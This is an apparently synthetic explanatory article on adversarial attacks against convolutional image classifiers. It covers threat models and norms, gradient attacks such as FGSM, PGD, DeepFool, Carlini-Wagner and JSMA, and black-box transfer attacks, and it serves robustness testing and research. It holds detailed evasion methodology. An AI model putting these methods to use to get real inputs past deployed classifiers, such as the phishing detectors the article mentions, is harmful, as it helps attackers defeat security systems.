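# Adversarial testing of convolutional image classifiers

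## What is an adversarial test of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". The convolutional neural network (CNN) was the standard design for most of the 2010s and is still widely used. Developers usually test a classifier by running it on pictures not used in its training and counting the correct labels. In an adversarial test, the tester starts with the same pictures but may alter each one, within a stated limit, to try to find a version that the classifier gets wrong, called an adversarial example. Researchers call this search an attack even when nobody involved has hostile intentions.

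An adversarial test deliberately searches for failures, unlike a test that simply adds noise. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Random trials are a poor way to find rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. A deliberate search may find the same failure quickly.

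Most of the experiments use one of three public image collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes, including frogs and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly receive them at 224 × 224 pixels.

### From pixels to a loss

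A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour picture has three such grids, so a CIFAR-10 image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Software usually divides each number by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

The first layer of a CNN contains a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, say 5 × 5. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It repeats this across the image with the same weights, producing a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function to each map, often one that sets negative numbers to zero, and the next layer slides its own filters over the resulting maps. Numbers deep in the network therefore depend on wide regions of the image. The last layer gives each class a raw score, called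 a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, then

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong this answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.41, and it would be 4.6 if the probability of "cat" fell to 1%.

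During training, the image stays fixed while the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The program computes the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In an attack, the tester keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values instead. In the example, the loss rises if the cat logit falls or the dog logit rises. The tester applies the chain rule backward through the layers to find how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result is a grid of the same shape as the image, showing which direction to change each value to raise the loss and how fast the loss changes with it.

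Many small changes to pixel values can together change the loss a lot. Suppose that each of the 3,072 entries in the gradient had a size of 0.05. Moving every pixel value by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the loss would increase it by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8, provided the gradient stays roughly constant over so short a step. Steps of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, and would typically change the loss by less than 0.1.

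### Measuring the change

Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ the change. The altered image $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if its highest logit belongs to a class other than $y$, its pixel values are still valid, and $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ reduces the whole grid of changes to a single size, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size the tester is allowed.

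Four norms are common. If a four-pixel greyscale image with values 120, 64, 200 and 31 is altered to 123, 60, 200 and 31, the changes are +3, −4, 0 and 0.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of this change, in pixel steps |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values that differ | 2 (a count) |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes, 3 + 4 | 7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 4 |

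On the scale from 0 to 1 the last three become 7/255, 5/255 and 4/255, while the ℓ0 size is still 2.

A budget is hard to interpret without its norm and the image size. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the tester change every value by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale. The largest such change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. An ℓ0 budget allows changes of any size to a few values. Robustness under one norm need not carry over to another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a network may withstand changes spread over the whole image and still be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

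The budget limits how much the tester can change an image and is meant to keep its correct label the same. According to Carlini and colleagues, the definition depends on the assumption that a small change under the chosen norm does not alter the true class. The mathematics does not guarantee this, and a large enough budget would let the tester turn an image of a cat into an image of a dog.

### Where the practice began

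*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls attacks of this kind evasion. Evasion alters the inputs to a finished model, whereas poisoning interferes with a model during training. The report traces evasion back to a 1988 paper and to 2004 work on spam filters. According to the report, two groups independently discovered in 2013 that gradients are an effective way to find adversarial examples.

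Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the problem from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper whose public copy dates from 2017. Their demonstration on images used a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s in MNIST. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so its gradient is the list of weights. The team took a 3 and followed the gradient for 500 steps under an ℓ1 budget of 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. The result only weakly resembled a 7, but the classifier reliably misclassified it. In a second run, they added a term that pulled the picture towards known 7s, and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. Such a picture is no longer obviously a 3, so a budget of this size does not guarantee that the true label stays the same.

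Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and produced them for large CNNs. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the image, measured by ℓ2 distance, that would make the network assign that label. AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled several altered photographs "ostrich". They also compared their method with random noise on MNIST, using non-convolutional networks. Accuracy was 51% under noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read, and 0% under far smaller adversarial changes.

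### Goals and knowledge

A budget is one part of a threat model, security researchers' term for the rules under which the tester works. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the adversary's capabilities, goals and knowledge.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if only one particular wrong label does. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not the reverse, so targeted attacks are harder. The distinction matters most on ImageNet, whose classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, because an untargeted attack there may only make the classifier confuse two breeds of terrier.

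Adversarial attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which in practice means knowing its weights and therefore being able to compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and observe the output, which may be a score for every class or only the winning label. Attacks that use only the label are called decision-based. Black-box attackers can also train a substitute network, attack it using its gradients, and try the resulting images on the target. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

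Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker by default, meaning one who knows everything about the system. Designs tend not to stay secret, and a network that withstands this attacker also withstands one who knows less. They allow the defender to keep a few secrets, as in cryptography, such as random numbers generated anew for each image.

### Counting the failures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after the attack searches within the budget for changes that cause errors. The attack success rate is usually the share of initially correct images that the network mislabels after the attack.

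Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. The network gets 900 right before the attack and 600 right after it, so clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy 60%. Under attack the network fails on 400 images out of 1,000, or 40%. But 100 of those were wrong from the start, and the attack broke only 300 of the 900 that it had to work on. Its success rate is 33%. In general,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

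A success rate on its own can mislead. A much worse network, with 60% clean and 40% robust accuracy, also has a success rate of 33%, although it fails on 60% of all images. Definitions also vary. Some papers require the network to have classified the original image correctly, as Carlini and colleagues note, and others count any altered image whose label differs from the original's. Readers need to know the denominator of each published rate before comparing two of them.

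All of these figures belong to one value of $\varepsilon$. If the tester instead finds, for each image, the size of the smallest change that causes an error, a single run yields robust accuracy at every budget. The robustness curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\|\delta_i^*\|_p > \varepsilon\,\big],$$

where $\delta_i^*$ is the smallest harmful change to image $i$ and the bracket contributes 1 when the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. Take five images. The network mislabels the first without any help, so its distance is 0, and the others give way at 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 12/255. The curve starts at 80%, which is the clean accuracy. It has dropped to 40% at a budget of 4/255 and to 20% at 8/255.

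The curves of two networks can cross, in which case which network looks better depends on the budget. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings changed when they varied the budget away from the reference values of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, 17 networks moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places under the ℓ∞ norm.

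### Why the result is an upper bound

The quantity that a tester would like to know is the worst case within the budget,

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $f$ the network. Nobody can compute it by trying every possibility. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which allows something like $10^{3780}$ different pictures. The tester has to search, and a search can miss.

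Finding one adversarial example within the budget proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may mean either that no such example exists or that the attack was too weak to find it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound.

The gap can be large, as Biggio and colleagues had already found. Their main experiment concerned malicious PDF files, and the budget was the number of keywords the attacker could add. Linear classifiers nearly always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Small neural networks seemed far more robust because their scores were almost flat over much of the input space, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When the team added the term that pulls an input towards known harmless examples, the attack had a direction to follow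 again and evaded the same networks much more often. The first result alone would have overstated the networks' robustness.

### Security and the worst case

People run these tests for two main reasons, and each calls for different limits on the tester. If the concern is security, the limits should match what a real attacker could do. Someone trying to get a fake bank page past a phishing detector probably cannot read its weights, but has no particular reason to keep the changes tiny. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using gradients, and an ℓ∞ test at 8/255 would have been poor preparation for such changes.

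The other reason is to learn how a network behaves in the worst case, whether or not anyone intends to attack it. Here the tester should have every advantage, including the weights and as much computing time as is practical, and the only requirement on the budget is that changes within it preserve the correct label. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a strong attacker fails under these conditions, that is strong evidence that chance disturbances within the budget will not cause errors either. A successful attack does not support the opposite conclusion, because it proves that a harmful change exists but not how often one would occur by chance. For example, the network classified the digits discussed earlier correctly half the time under heavy noise, but never after adversarial changes.

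Most published tests use norm budgets, which suit the second purpose better than the first. Carlini and colleagues concede that such a threat model is "highly limited", but argue that a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. This argument is convincing when an attacker can set pixel values directly, for instance by uploading a file. It is less convincing when the network receives its images from a camera, which may not faithfully record a change of a few steps in pixel value.

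## How are adversarial images computed from a network's gradients?

White-box attacks differ in how many gradients they compute for each image. The earliest ran a long numerical search, while the fastest computes only one gradient. Most later attacks are designed to come close to the accuracy of the search with less computation, which can be conveniently measured in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the logits, and a backward pass computes one gradient.

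A classifier with three pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Call the pixel values $a$, $b$ and $c$, each between 0 and 1, and let the score be

$$s = 2a - b + 0.5c - 0.6.$$

The score is the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the only other label, so a negative score changes the label. The original image has the values $(a, b, c) = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6)$ and a score of 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.3. The score is linear, so its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) at every image, and an attacker can lower the score by lowering $a$, raising $b$ and lowering $c$. The cross-entropy loss is $L = \ln(1 + e^{-s})$, which is 0.55 at the original image and grows as the score falls, so raising the loss in this example means lowering the score.

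### A slow search and a single step

Szegedy and colleagues could not solve directly for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$, so they minimised a sum of two terms:

$$\lambda\,\|\delta\|_2 + L(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{with } x + \delta \in [0,1]^m.$$

The second term is the loss against the wrong label, and it falls as the network's output moves towards that label. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the size of the change counts. For each value of $\lambda$, they ran a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel value valid. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation routine that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

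In the three-pixel example the loss for the wrong label is $\ln(1+e^{s})$. With $\lambda = 1.2$ the best compromise is a change of length 0.09, which leaves the score positive and the label intact. With $\lambda = 0.8$ the label flips, but the change has a length of 0.40, about three times what is needed. At 1.1 the length is 0.17. The search closes in on $\lambda \approx 1.146$, where the change has a length of 0.131 and the score is exactly zero. (Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the minimum weight. With the formula in this form, the smallest change actually comes from the largest weight that still produces the wrong label.)

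The method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. For a neural network it gives only an approximation. It is also slow, because each trial value of $\lambda$ requires a full optimisation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that the method took more than 50 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network on a 2015 laptop.

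The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues took 0.18 seconds on the same network. It uses one forward and one backward pass:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The sign function replaces each nonzero entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 and leaves zeros unchanged, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. In the example, the gradient of the loss is (−0.85, +0.43, −0.21) and its signs are (−, +, −). A step of 0.1 gives the image (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), whose score is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.05, so the label flips.

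Each of the three pixels can move up or down by 0.1, which gives eight possible patterns, and only this one works. It lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. The next best pattern moves $c$ the wrong way and lowers the score by 0.25, which leaves it at +0.05. A tester who picked signs at random would succeed one time in eight.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel can change independently by up to $\varepsilon$. No attack can do better against a linear score than the sign step, because it moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability. Their model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after a sign step of 0.25.

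For a linear score there is also a formula for the smallest change that reaches the boundary between the labels. If $w$ is the gradient of the score, the size of that change in the ℓp norm is

$$\frac{|s|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The ℓ∞ distance thus depends on the sum of the absolute weights (3.5 here), the ℓ2 distance on the Euclidean length of the weight vector (2.29), and the ℓ1 distance on the largest absolute weight (2). The formula does not cover the ℓ0 distance, but that is easy to find without it.

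| Norm | Smallest change to ($a$, $b$, $c$) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.086, +0.086, −0.086) | 0.086 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.114, +0.057, −0.029) | 0.131 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.15, 0, 0) | 0.15 |
| ℓ0 | (−0.15, 0, 0) | 1 pixel |

Each of these changes brings the score to zero, and a slightly larger one makes it negative. The sign step of 0.1 was therefore a little bigger than necessary.

### When the function is curved

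A real network is not linear, so its gradient changes as the image changes. One extra term is enough to reproduce this in the example:

$$s = 2a - b + 0.5c - 0.6 + 10(a - 0.5)(c - 0.6).$$

At the original image, the new term and its gradient are zero, so the score is still 0.3 and the gradient is still (2, −1, 0.5). FGSM therefore makes the same move as before, but the score at (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) is now +0.05 and the attack fails.

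It fails because the best direction for $c$ depends on $a$. The score changes with $c$ at a rate of 0.5 + 10($a$ − 0.5), which becomes negative once $a$ drops below 0.45, so the attacker should then raise $c$. An adversarial example exists within the budget at (0.4, 0.5, 0.7), where the score is −0.05, but a step based on the gradient at the original image moves $c$ in the wrong direction.

The remedy is to take small steps and compute the gradient again after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, called this the basic iterative method:

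$$x^{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If a pixel value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, the clipping function moves it back to that limit. It also keeps every value within the valid range.

With steps of 0.02, the attack on the curved example begins like FGSM. After three steps, $a$ has fallen to 0.44 and $c$ to 0.54. The sign for $c$ has reversed, so $c$ starts to rise while $a$ keeps falling. By the fifth step, $a$ and $b$ have reached their limits. The score is 0 after the sixth step and −0.01 after the seventh, which flips the label. The attack uses fourteen passes, compared with two for FGSM.

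Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to one step of the 255-step pixel scale. Their rule of thumb for the number of iterations was the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ counted in the same steps. A budget of 8/255 therefore gets ten iterations, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its budget. They also found that enlarging FGSM's single step did little to strengthen the attack on ImageNet, where accuracy stayed roughly level as the budget rose to 32/255.

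The same loop becomes a targeted attack if the tester replaces $y$ with a wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class the network had rated least likely, which is usually very unlike the true one.

### Projected gradient descent

The basic iterative method always starts from the original image, and on a curved function the starting point can decide where the attack ends up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from a random point within the budget. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the update

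$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ moves a point outside that set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget this projection is the same as clipping. For an ℓ2 budget it shrinks the whole change until its length is $\varepsilon$, and the attacker normally steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and not along its signs. The tester can run the attack from several random starts and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

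Papers use the name "PGD" inconsistently. *AuxBlocks* (2019) treats the basic iterative method and PGD as one attack, whereas Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, distinguish PGD by its random start. A reader comparing two "PGD" results should check whether each used a random start, and how many steps and restarts it used.

Raising the loss step by step can end at a local maximum, where no small step raises it further although much higher points may exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many distinct maxima, about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, but with nearly the same loss. Some of the changes to the images even had a negative inner product with the gradient at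 the original image, meaning that they pointed partly against it, so no single step along that gradient could have produced them.

From this evidence they conjectured that an attack with access only to gradients would not find much better maxima than PGD does, though they conceded that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. Ten images are also a small sample, however many starts each one had.

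Their accuracy figures show that the amount of computation still matters. They tested an adversarially trained MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one start. It fell to 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starts, which takes about 4,000 passes per image. The extra starts were not redundant even though their average losses were similar, because one success in twenty is enough to make the network misclassify an image.

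*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. The tester must still choose the step size, number of steps and loss, and a poor choice of any of them weakens the attack.

### Going straight to the boundary

PGD looks for any error within a fixed budget. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is a minimum-norm attack and uses the distance formula for linear scores. At each iteration it replaces the curved score with its linear approximation at the current image, computes the smallest ℓ2 change that would bring that approximation to zero, and makes the change:

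$$\delta_i = -\frac{s(x_i)}{\|\nabla s(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla s(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + \delta_i.$$

It stops when the label changes. To get clear of the boundary, it finally multiplies the total change by 1.02.

With the linear three-pixel score, one iteration lands exactly on the boundary, at a distance of 0.131. With the curved score, the same move leaves a value of +0.03. A second iteration, using a recomputed gradient, brings the score just below zero, and the total change has length 0.145.

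With more than two classes, the attack repeats the distance calculation for every wrong class $k$,

$$\frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y\|_2},$$

and moves towards the class with the smallest result. The initial label stands in for $y$ throughout. Each iteration then needs one backward pass per class, or about eleven passes in all on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 classes this becomes expensive, and the implementation described in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of an attack software library, lets the tester limit how many classes to try. According to the same manual, DeepFool cannot be aimed at a chosen label.

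Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On the CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50. DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's own ℓ2 length, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. The ℓ2 comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM is built for the ℓ∞ norm. FGSM also ran with one budget for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so most images received a bigger change than necessary. When measured in ℓ∞, FGSM's changes were three times as large as DeepFool's.

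Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy. It moves toward the boundary from its current point and never checks whether another point on the boundary is closer to the original. In the curved example, changes of −0.115, +0.05 and +0.033 also make the score negative, and their length is only 0.130, so DeepFool's answer was about 12% longer than necessary.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

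In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner returned to the slow search of Szegedy and colleagues and changed its loss. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes their attack as a response to defensive distillation, a training method that had made both FGSM and L-BFGS less effective. The attack minimises

$$\lambda\,\|\delta\|_p + \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big).$$

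The second term is a logit margin, which measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit. It is zero when the target class has the highest logit.

In the linear example, the margin term equals the score while the score is positive and is zero afterwards. Moving one unit of ℓ2 distance in the best direction lowers the score by 2.29. So for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 2.29, moving in that direction lowers the margin term by more than it raises the distance penalty until the score reaches zero. Moving further only raises the penalty, so the minimum is always at a distance of 0.131. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so the earlier search overshot at $\lambda = 0.8$ and had to find the right weight precisely. On a nonlinear network, the Carlini-Wagner attack still needs a search over $\lambda$, but the search can be less precise.

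To make the wrong label win by a clear margin, a tester can replace the 0 in the formula with $-\kappa$. The attack then continues until the target label leads by $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner wrote versions for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The attack usually runs for hundreds or thousands of steps at each of several values of $\lambda$, so it can easily take a thousand times as much computation as FGSM.

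### Why cross-entropy fails on an overconfident network

The change of loss has another advantage, which matters for PGD too. In the three-pixel classifier the probability of the correct label is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p)\,\nabla_x s.$$

The factor $1 - p$ is 0.43 at the original score of 0.3 but about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at a score of 20. Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. The computer therefore rounds $p$ to 1 and computes $1 - p$ as exactly 0. Every entry of the gradient and its sign are then zero, so the image does not change.

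A classifier can give an image a high score and still be easy to fool. Multiplying the linear score by 100 gives $200a - 100b + 50c - 60$. The original image now scores 30, and FGSM has no effect at any budget. But the score still changes sign at the same images, and the smallest harmful ℓ∞ change is still 0.086.

In a network with a separate logit for each class, the gradient vanishes in stages as the margin grows. At a margin of 20, the gradient entry for the correct logit rounds to zero, but the entries for the wrong logits are tiny numbers that 32-bit arithmetic can still represent. The attack can still raise a wrong logit, but the gradient no longer shows how to lower the correct one. The remaining entries vanish only at a margin of around 100.

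The logit margin avoids this rounding because its gradient does not contain the factor $1 - p$. In the enlarged example the gradient is (200, −100, 50), which has the same signs as before. The size of the margin still depends on the scale of the logits, so multiplying all the logits by 100 would require changing $\lambda$ in the Carlini-Wagner formula by the same factor to keep the balance between its two terms.

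Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein removed this dependence in 2020 with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Let $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ be the three highest logits. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The loss is negative while the network is right and positive once it is wrong, so the attacker tries to raise it. For a picture of a cat with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither the loss nor its gradient with respect to the pixels, but it reduces the cross-entropy from 0.41 to a number that the computer rounds to zero. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because dividing by $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ would give −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero. The loss therefore needs at least three classes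 and can't be used on the three-pixel classifier, which has only two.

Careful testers try more than one loss, because cross-entropy remains useful on networks that are not overconfident. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, twenty steps with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8%, and thirty steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss reduced it to 46.8%.

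### Changing only a few pixels

An ℓ0 budget is awkward for gradient methods, because the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient: it jumps by one when a pixel first moves and then stays flat. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses gradients only to rank the pixels. As Podder and Ghosh explain, the Jacobian, the table of how each output changes with each pixel value, determines which pixels to alter. To make the network choose class $t$, the attacker gives pixel value $i$ the priority

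$$S_i = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}\,\Big|\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|$$

if raising it would raise the target logit and lower the sum of the others, and a priority of zero if not. For changes that darken a pixel the signs are reversed. The attacker pushes the pixel with the highest priority to its limit, recomputes the table and repeats until the label changes.

In the linear example, $a$ has the largest weight, so JSMA would lower it from 0.5 to 0. The score becomes −0.7, so changing this one pixel flips the label. Pixel $b$ could also flip the label alone but would have to rise by more than 0.3. Pixel $c$ could not flip it alone, because lowering $c$ to its minimum of 0 only brings the score to exactly zero.

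Each round of JSMA needs one backward pass per class, or ten on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The attack is also greedy, so it does not undo changes to pixels that later prove unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack works in the opposite direction. It solves the ℓ2 problem, restores the pixel that contributes least to the result, and repeats with the remaining pixels until it can no longer change the label.

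### Current tools

The step size is the most troublesome setting in PGD. Large steps jump back and forth over a maximum, while small ones may not reach it in the available iterations. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein published together with the DLR loss, adjusts the step as it runs. It starts with a step of twice the budget and adds some momentum, so that each move partly continues the previous one. At scheduled checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Each iteration still takes one forward and one backward pass, and the tester only has to choose how many iterations to run.

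Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack addresses DeepFool's tendency to drift away from the original image. Like DeepFool, it approximates the boundary by a flat surface and projects onto it, but it also accounts for the limits on pixel values. It projects both the current image and the original onto that surface and moves to a weighted mixture of the two results, which biases the search towards points near the original. Once it finds an adversarial example, it steps part of the way back to the original and searches again from there. AutoAttack combines FAB with two versions of Auto-PGD, each using a different loss, and an attack that needs no gradients.

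To trace whole robustness curves, Scionis and colleagues assembled a pool of seven minimum-norm solvers. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) shrinks the budget towards the smallest harmful change found so far after a successful step, and expands the budget after a failure. On the linear example, a run that started with a budget of 0.1 would succeed, shrink the budget to perhaps 0.08, fail, expand it and settle near 0.086.

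Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD) instead updates the image and the weight between the size of the change and the loss together during the run. This removes the outer search over $\lambda$ that made the L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner attacks slow. A "proximal" step then shrinks the change in a way suited to the norm. For ℓ1, it reduces the magnitude of every entry in the change by a small amount and sets entries smaller than that amount to zero.

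σ-zero is a specialist for ℓ0 and replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation,

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.15 counts as 0.96 of a pixel value and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the sum has a gradient that the attack can follow. After each step, σ-zero also sets changes below a threshold to zero, and it adjusts the threshold depending on whether the attack is currently succeeding.

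Scionis and colleagues added APGD_min, a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. It uses the gradient to make the same first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary as in the linear example, and sets its initial budget from that estimate. It then shrinks or expands the budget as FMN does, scaling the step size in proportion.

They allowed each run 500 steps, or 1,000 passes, and repeated runs from random starts or with different target classes. They greedily divided 12,000 passes per image among the solvers, repeatedly adding passes where doing so most improved the results on 17 networks. The totals below include the repeated runs, and a dash means the solver does not support the norm. PDGD is a relative of PDPGD for the ℓ2 norm, and ALMA is another method that adjusts the weight between size and loss as it runs.

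| Solver | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 8,500 | – | – | – |
| APGD_min | – | 9,000 | 2,900 | 7,500 |
| PDPGD | 3,200 | 2,700 | 0 | 3,500 |
| PDGD | – | – | 6,100 | – |
| ALMA | – | 0 | 3,000 | – |
| FMN | 300 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |

The seventh solver, DDN, works only in ℓ2 and received no passes. The procedure allocated passes based only on what each solver added to the others, so receiving none does not prove that a solver is weak. APGD_min received passes under both cross-entropy and the DLR loss in all three norms it supports. The mixture of solvers suggests that a tester should not rely on a single algorithm, even within one norm.

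All seven solvers need gradients that can guide the search for an adversarial image. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool does not faithfully test defences that obscure the gradient or contain non-differentiable components.

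## How are adversarial images found without seeing inside the network?

Every attack described so far starts with a backward pass, which requires the network's weights. A black-box tester doesn't have them and must instead get a search direction from a substitute network or from the probabilities or labels the target returns. Each image submitted to the target counts as one query, and testers usually measure a black-box attack's efficiency by how many queries it needs for each image it attacks.

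### Transfer from a substitute network

A transfer attack computes an adversarial image on a substitute network and then tries it on the target, so it can work with a single query. But the substitute has to resemble the target, and training one normally requires similar data. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reduced the need for such data. According to *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), in their method the attacker generates synthetic images while training the substitute and labels them with the target's predictions. The method worked on MNIST, where images of one class look much alike, but Brendel and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown it working on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

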